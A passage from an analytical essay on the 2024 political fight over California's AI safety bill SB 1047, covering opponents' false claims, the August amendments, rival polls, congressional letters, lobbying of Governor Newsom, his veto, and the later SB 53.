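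The claim was false. The bill's June and July texts required a safety protocol that gave "reasonable assurance" against unreasonable risk, and stated that this "does not mean full certainty or practical certainty". Brookings found the same error in other opponents' statements, including a letter from Caltech researchers that called the supposed requirement "virtually impossible". Ramaswamy quoted the sentence about certainty in his August letter, so at least one senior person at a16z knew by then that the bill did not require proof.

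He used the quotation to make the better argument that the bill said what reasonable assurance did not mean but never defined it, which left developers to guess how much testing would satisfy a court. This is a fair criticism of the drafting, but much narrower than the claim that developers had to prove a negative.

### What the August amendments changed

Wiener accepted the main amendments on 15 August. They appeared in print on 19 August, and another revision followed on 22 August. The table compares the text that Ramaswamy criticised with the version that reached Newsom.

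| Subject | Text of 3 July | Final text |
|---|---|---|
| Annual certificate | Under penalty of perjury | Signed statement, no perjury clause |
| Standard for developers | "Reasonable assurance" | "Reasonable care" |
| Fine-tuning that creates a new covered model | 3 × 10^25 operations | 3 × 10^25 operations and over $10 million |
| Shutdown duty | "A covered model" | "A covered model controlled by a developer" |
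| Yearly outside audits | From 2028 | From 2026 |

The first four changes removed the basis for the perjury objection, gave developers a standard that courts have applied for centuries, protected startups that spend little on fine-tuning, and fixed the gap in the definition of a shutdown. The final text also exempted safety protocols and audit reports from public records requests. Ramaswamy had warned that competitors could use such requests to obtain confidential information. The earlier start for audits made the bill stricter.

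Brookings thought that misrepresentation had probably helped to remove "reasonable assurance" from the bill. Opponents can win real concessions by distorting a bill, but Wiener was also under other pressure to amend this one. In July, the AI company Anthropic told him that it could not support the bill without changes to "rigid, ambiguous, or burdensome rules", according to KQED, a San Francisco public broadcaster. Anthropic also asked for the limits on lawsuits brought before any harm had occurred. Some of the amendments fixed real defects, and Wiener would have had reason to make them even if every critic had described the bill accurately.

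Critics kept raising the shutdown objection after the bill was amended. THE Journal's *California AI Regulation Bill Moves to Assembly Vote with Key Amendments* (2024) carried a statement on 19 August that developers would have to halt "the model and all derivative models". According to the same statement, the bill covered models of "similar performance" to those trained with 10^26 operations, but Wiener had dropped that test by June, so the writer was criticising a draft from the spring. Lovely wrote later in August that the open-source claim was still a crucial part of the campaign. Critics also kept predicting that companies would leave, since no amendment specified which companies outside California the bill would apply to.

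### False claims and the founders' consent

YC's claim about jail was false, but YC made it under its own name, so it isn't evidence of astroturfing. The error doesn't prove that YC lied either, since someone who misunderstood perjury could have written it in good faith.

The claim matters more for judging the founders' signatures. YC said it had gathered them in less than 48 hours, and the letter came out the day after the amended text did. Few signers can have studied that text, and many probably relied on the letter's account of it. A founder who signed because she feared going to prison if a stranger misused her software was sincere, but she was objecting to something the bill did not do. Legislators could reasonably have given her signature less weight.

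No one can say how many founders signed for that reason. YC's letter also raised open-source AI and the choice of threshold, and a founder who cared about those might have signed without the sentence about jail. After Wiener's letter of 1 July, YC could have corrected the sentence and asked the signers whether they still agreed, but there is no public sign that it did.

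## The opponents' answer, the polls and the veto

### How opponents answered

Opponents answered the accusation that investors had used scare stories to stir up the outcry, though none seems to have replied to the word "astroturf", which few supporters had used. In its letter of 2 August, Andreessen Horowitz told Wiener that the objections came from "a broad and diverse community of entrepreneurs, experts, and academics" and rejected his "characterization of us as fearmongers". The firm also disclosed that funds it managed held investments in nearly 100 AI developers.

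The firm exaggerated when it claimed concerns from "nearly every major developer and investor in the AI ecosystem", since OpenAI had not yet taken a public position. But the opposition extended well beyond the firm's own circle. Politico's *Gavin Newsom and Silicon Valley quash AI safety effort* reports that startup founders "grilled" Wiener at YC's July event, and that Andrew Ng, a co-founder of the research group Google Brain, turned up unannounced to attack the bill. Although YC hosted the event, the founders were there to argue for themselves.

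Open-source developers had their own reasons for opposing the bill. Mark Surman, the president of Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, said a developer who had done proper safety tests could still be liable if someone else modified the model and caused harm. In Roll Call's *Members of Congress pushed back on California’s AI bill*, he added that Mozilla was "not against there being AI regulation, just the opposite". The AI Alliance, an open-source group, was hardly independent of big companies, since IBM and Meta founded it, but it had raised its own concerns in May, before a16z's podcast.

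The astroturfing charge fits Dean Ball, a research fellow at George Mason University's Mercatus Center, particularly poorly. He opposed the bill, but after the veto he called the AI safety movement "a long-term friend" of people who want technological progress. In a passage that Astral Codex Ten quoted, he suggested breaking SB 1047 into smaller bills on audits, whistleblowers and transparency, which someone fronting for a16z would have had little reason to do.

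### The countercharge

Opponents in turn accused AI safety philanthropy of organising and paying for the bill's support. Sanjana Friedman made this case in the technology publication Pirate Wires on 19 July 2024. She reported that the Center for AI Safety had received around $10 million from Open Philanthropy, a foundation close to effective altruism. She also quoted the senior policy counsel of the centre's lobbying arm, which was one of the bill's sponsors. The counsel said the centre had set up the arm "partially" because Senator Wiener had contacted it.

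Friedman's most damaging point concerned Dan Hendrycks, the centre's director. He had co-founded Gray Swan, which launched publicly three days before her article, and she wrote that the company's tools seemed suited to the audits the bill would require. Gray Swan (2024) replied on 25 July that it was not an auditing company and would not become one. It also announced that Hendrycks would give up his entire stake and stay on as an unpaid adviser. Astral Codex Ten, citing anonymous supporters of the bill, valued the stake at about $20 million, a figure that is hard to check for such a young company.

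Hendrycks had a real conflict of interest, because he could have profited if developers had bought his company's tools to prepare for the bill's yearly audits. But money probably didn't explain his support for the bill, because his centre had been warning about extinction from AI since at least 2023. His stake was the same kind of conflict as Li's startup, though he dealt with his within a week of the article.

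The actors' letter is a better test of whether supporters' campaigning was genuine. Fortune (2024) reported that in late September more than a hundred Hollywood figures, including Shonda Rhimes and Mark Hamill, signed a letter backing the bill. Ball said that Encode Justice, one of the bill's sponsors, had recruited them from the actors' union SAG-AFTRA. He argued that they knew little about catastrophic risk and simply disliked AI, and that some dismissed such risks.

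Astral Codex Ten partly agreed. It wrote that the union's own letter to Newsom sounded like it came from people who worried about AI copying their voices and would support almost any bill against AI. It found more specific interest in existential risk in the actors' later letter, and noted that a few people in show business had long cared about the subject. If Ball was right about some of the signers, they resemble the founders who signed YC's letter because they feared jail. Both groups were sincere but misunderstood the bill, which would not have protected actors' voices or jailed founders for honest mistakes.

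The two campaigns are much alike on the three tests. Interested organisations started both. Legislative papers named the bill's sponsors, and trade associations signed their own letters, but a legislator would have had to look elsewhere to learn who funded either. The people on both sides were real. Supporters also had more than one motive. Economic Security California Action wanted a public computing cluster, and Astral Codex Ten joked that the group "isn't part of our conspiracy".

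Some opponents went further and called the bill a plot by the largest AI companies to shut out competitors. This became hard to believe once Google, Meta and OpenAI had all opposed the bill.

### What the polls asked

Both sides also claimed to speak for the public, and both had polls to prove it.

| Date (2024) | Client or organiser | Respondents | Support |
|---|---|---|---|
| May | Center for AI Safety's lobbying arm | Californians | 77% |
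| July | AI Policy Institute (AIPI) | Californians | 59% |
| Early August | AIPI | California voters | 65% |
| 9–12 August | California Chamber of Commerce | 1,005 likely California voters | 28% |
| Late August | AIPI | Californians | 70% |
| 13–14 September | AIPI with Dean Ball | 1,018 likely California voters | 62% |
| September | Economic Security Project Action | Registered voters nationwide | 80% |

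The Chamber's result is the outlier because of the poll's wording. *California Statewide Survey regarding AI* (Rosenblatt, 2024) first told respondents that AI could bring California $400 billion in investment and up to 11 million jobs within five years. It then described SB 1047 as creating an agency "to determine how AI models can be developed". It said that the bill would make "small startup companies" risk fines of tens of millions of dollars if they disobeyed "state bureaucrats", and that some people said such rules would drive companies away. It gave no argument in favour of the bill and did not mention safety. After this description, 46 percent of respondents opposed the bill, 28 percent supported it and 26 percent were neutral.

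The new agency, the Frontier Model Division, was still in the bill at the time, but the description of the fines was false. The bill capped the fine for a first violation at 10 percent of a model's computing cost, so a $20 million fine was possible only for a model that cost at least $200 million in computing, and no small startup has one.

The Chamber told Lovely, who wrote about the poll in The American Prospect, that the question came directly from the bill's language. Wiener called it a "push poll question" about "a made-up bill no one is authoring". Lovely also reported that the Chamber got the result into Politico's California newsletter before publishing the full results. Rosenblatt's memo did not name the Chamber as his client, although the Chamber promoted the poll openly.

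Supporters' polls were fairer, but the groups that commissioned them also wanted a particular answer. AIPI campaigns for AI regulation and says it uses polling to press lawmakers to act. In AIPI's *SB 1047 Survey* (2024), the July poll, respondents read that developers would be liable if their models caused catastrophic harm and they "did not take appropriate precautions", a condition few people would object to. The question also included the objection that such laws would hit small and open-source developers hardest, and 20 percent opposed the bill. In early August, AIPI's version of the opposing case included a claim that supporters were fear-mongering, and only 16 percent of the voters it surveyed agreed with that version.

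The September poll is the most useful, because AIPI's director, Daniel Colson, wrote the questions with Ball. The main question, as given in AIPI's *2.5x More Voters Support SB1047 than Oppose it in Collaborative Poll*, described the safety protocols, audits, state board and civil suits, then the threat to open-source AI and the danger of concentrated power, and finally cyberattacks and biological weapons. Support was 62 percent and opposition 25 percent. The supporters' argument came last, which may have helped them a little, but hardly enough to explain a 37-point lead.

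Supporters had smaller leads on two further questions. When the pollsters set out more of each side's arguments, 54 percent agreed more with supporters and 28 percent with opponents. When they named prominent people and groups on each side, the split was 48 to 33. The smaller leads suggest that support was less firm than the first figure implies, but they don't prove that people changed their minds about the bill, because these questions asked which side respondents agreed with.

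Wording also affected answers about whether AI policy should be federal. When Rosenblatt asked where AI policies were "best addressed", respondents preferred the federal level by 51 to 25. When Colson and Ball asked whether California should lead if Congress did not act, 47 percent said yes and 34 percent wanted only federal rules.

The polls make it hard to believe in a broad public revolt against SB 1047. They can't show whether the founders' opposition was real, because founders are such a tiny fraction of California's voters that all of them could have opposed the bill without noticeably changing the results. They also don't show how strongly anyone felt. Many respondents were probably hearing about the bill for the first time from the pollster, and saying yes in an online survey takes much less conviction than phoning a legislator.

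### The House Democrats

Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrat on the House science committee, acknowledged in a letter to Wiener on 7 August that members of Congress rarely intervene in state bills (House Science Committee Democrats, 2024). On 15 August she and seven other California Democrats asked Newsom to veto the bill. They wrote that methods for measuring AI risks were "still in their infancy" and that the bill concentrated on hypothetical dangers at the expense of present ones such as deepfakes.

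Four days later, Lofgren and Eshoo (2024) wrote to Assembly Speaker Robert Rivas about the amended bill. Anna Eshoo, like Lofgren, represented part of Silicon Valley. They praised the amendments and supported the whistleblower protections, but still saw "a lack of evidentiary basis" for such a restrictive law. They said their staff regularly discussed AI risks with academics, civil society, companies and venture capitalists. Politico reported that Lofgren personally lobbied other lawmakers before a key vote.

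Lovely found that Lofgren, Eshoo and Ro Khanna, another signer, had together received $4.2 million from AI companies, AI investors and software firms whose trade groups opposed the bill. He also noted that Lofgren's daughter worked on Google's legal team. The $4.2 million covers their whole careers and includes donations from employees, many of whom must have been their constituents. It shows that the three had close ties to the industry, as one would expect of representatives from Silicon Valley, but it doesn't show that anyone bought the letter.

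Lovely also thought the letter echoed industry lobbyists' arguments. In turn, the eight groups in Chamber of Progress's coalition soon cited the House letter in their own veto request, which R Street Institute published. Newsom could therefore hear much the same argument from a trade group and a member of Congress, each supporting the other.

Pelosi's motives attracted more speculation. Her household had large holdings in Nvidia and other technology companies, and Politico reported that many people saw her statement as an attempt to undercut Wiener, a likely rival to her daughter for Pelosi's seat in Congress. She may also have simply agreed with Lofgren. The public record does not show which of these explanations is right.

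### Lobbying the governor

Once the bill had passed, only Newsom could stop it, and opponents had good access to him. Lovely, citing Fast Company, wrote that a16z had hired Jason Kinney to lobby for a veto. Kinney was a friend of Newsom's, and in 2020 Newsom had attended his birthday dinner at the French Laundry restaurant in breach of the state's Covid rules. YC, which had never formally lobbied in California before, also hired a lobbyist with close ties to the governor.

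Ron Conway, an early investor in many technology companies, also fought the bill. He was among the technology executives and investors who each gave more than $100,000 to Newsom's 2021 campaign against a recall, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Careful not to stifle innovation, Newsom hesitates on major tech bills* (2024). Transformer's opinion piece *Gavin Newsom has caved to the billionaires* said Conway had reportedly lobbied hard and had "seemingly" threatened Wiener's career. It gave no details of the threat, so that allegation deserves little weight. Conway had previously supported Wiener too.

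Lobbying of this kind isn't astroturfing, though it may well be worse for democracy than a padded petition.

Newsom was fairly candid about the pressure, telling the Los Angeles Times that the bill had "created its own weather system" and that his decision on it could depend on "who the last person on the call was". In mid-September he had watched two leading figures in AI argue about the bill backstage at a conference.

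### The veto message

In his veto message to the state Senate on 29 September, Newsom (2024) objected that the bill covered models based on their size and cost, regardless of how people would use them. He wrote that it applied strict standards to "even the most basic functions" of a large system, whether or not the system was making critical decisions or handling sensitive data. Smaller, specialised models might prove just as dangerous, he argued, so the bill could give the public "a false sense of security".

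Newsom's veto message leaves out most of the campaign's best-known claims, including those about jail, perjury, kill switches and open-source AI. He also rejected the argument, made by OpenAI and the House Democrats, that the issue should be left to the federal government, writing that a "California-only approach may well be warranted". His worry about small models conflicts with the campaign's main complaint, that the bill would burden startups.

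Astral Codex Ten concluded that nobody really held the view Newsom had expressed, and that the constituency for a bill covering small models was "zero". This is a slight overstatement, because Lofgren and Eshoo had worried that a law for a few big firms would let those firms shape the rules, and they wanted small firms to be able to comply with "the same requirements as large firms".

Newsom's other points were closer to what opponents had told him. a16z had called the thresholds arbitrary and argued that regulation normally begins when a company deploys a product. His demand for "empirical evidence and science" resembles the complaint Lofgren and Eshoo had copied to his office in August. A charitable reading is that Newsom wanted to regulate uses of AI instead of models. Astral Codex Ten replied that a rule about uses does little to stop a terrorist who has downloaded a dangerous model.

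Senator Scott Wiener complained in his office's statement, *Senator Wiener Responds to Governor Newsom Vetoing Landmark AI Bill*, that the governor had faulted the bill both for going too far and for not going far enough. He said he would have welcomed this input while there was still time to change the text.

### Did the campaign cause the veto?

Jacobin's *With Newsom's Veto, Big Tech Beats Democracy* (2024) called the veto "the result of a tech industry pressure campaign". The evidence for this is circumstantial but not negligible. Opponents had hired people close to Newsom, major donors sided with them, and Marc Andreessen, Conway and Tan thanked or praised him after the veto. Kim-Mai Cutler, an investor active in San Francisco politics, told Politico that Newsom was unlikely to sign a bill with "that much organized local opposition", especially from an industry so important to the state's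 tax revenue.

But Newsom may not have needed much persuading. Politico called the veto one of his least surprising decisions of the year, and he had already vetoed restrictions on self-driving trucks. Yet that same year he signed a bill limiting addictive social media feeds for children, over the objections of the tech industry groups Chamber of Progress and NetChoice. No document or first-hand account has emerged that ties the SB 1047 veto to a particular lobbyist, donor or letter.

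Even if the campaign was decisive, a16z's part in it may not have been. Astral Codex Ten's sources considered the firm only one of several major players, and perhaps not the most politically influential. The public petitions seem even less important, since the people with the best chance of changing Newsom's mind could phone him.

He also announced that Li would help lead a group developing new safeguards, which annoyed supporters of the bill who remembered her op-ed and her startup. Li answered that if a startup founder had a conflict of interest, so did the leaders of big technology companies who were already advising governments.

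### After the veto

Casado, by then tired of leading the debate, told a Fortune conference in December 2024, "I should be a voice, but I should not drive the conversation," as Brice reported. He hoped academics and technologists would take over.

His firm stayed involved. By August 2025 a16z and YC were backing what Bloomberg Law's *Venture Capitalists Lead Lobbying Against State AI Safety Bills* (2025) called a "lobbying blitz" against a similar bill in New York. The bill still became law and takes effect in January 2027. That month, a16z and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, also openly backed Leading the Future, a new network of super PACs with more than $100 million in initial commitments. Super PACs can spend unlimited sums on elections but must report their donors.

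Wiener returned with a narrower bill, SB 53, which Newsom signed on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after the veto. It requires large AI developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents, and it protects whistleblowers. It leaves out SB 1047's requirements for shutdown and outside audits, and is fairly close to two of the three smaller bills Ball had proposed. Anthropic endorsed SB 53, and Meta called it a step in the right direction. TechCrunch's *Scott Wiener on his fight to make Big Tech disclose AI’s dangers* observed that Silicon Valley no longer seemed to be at war with him.
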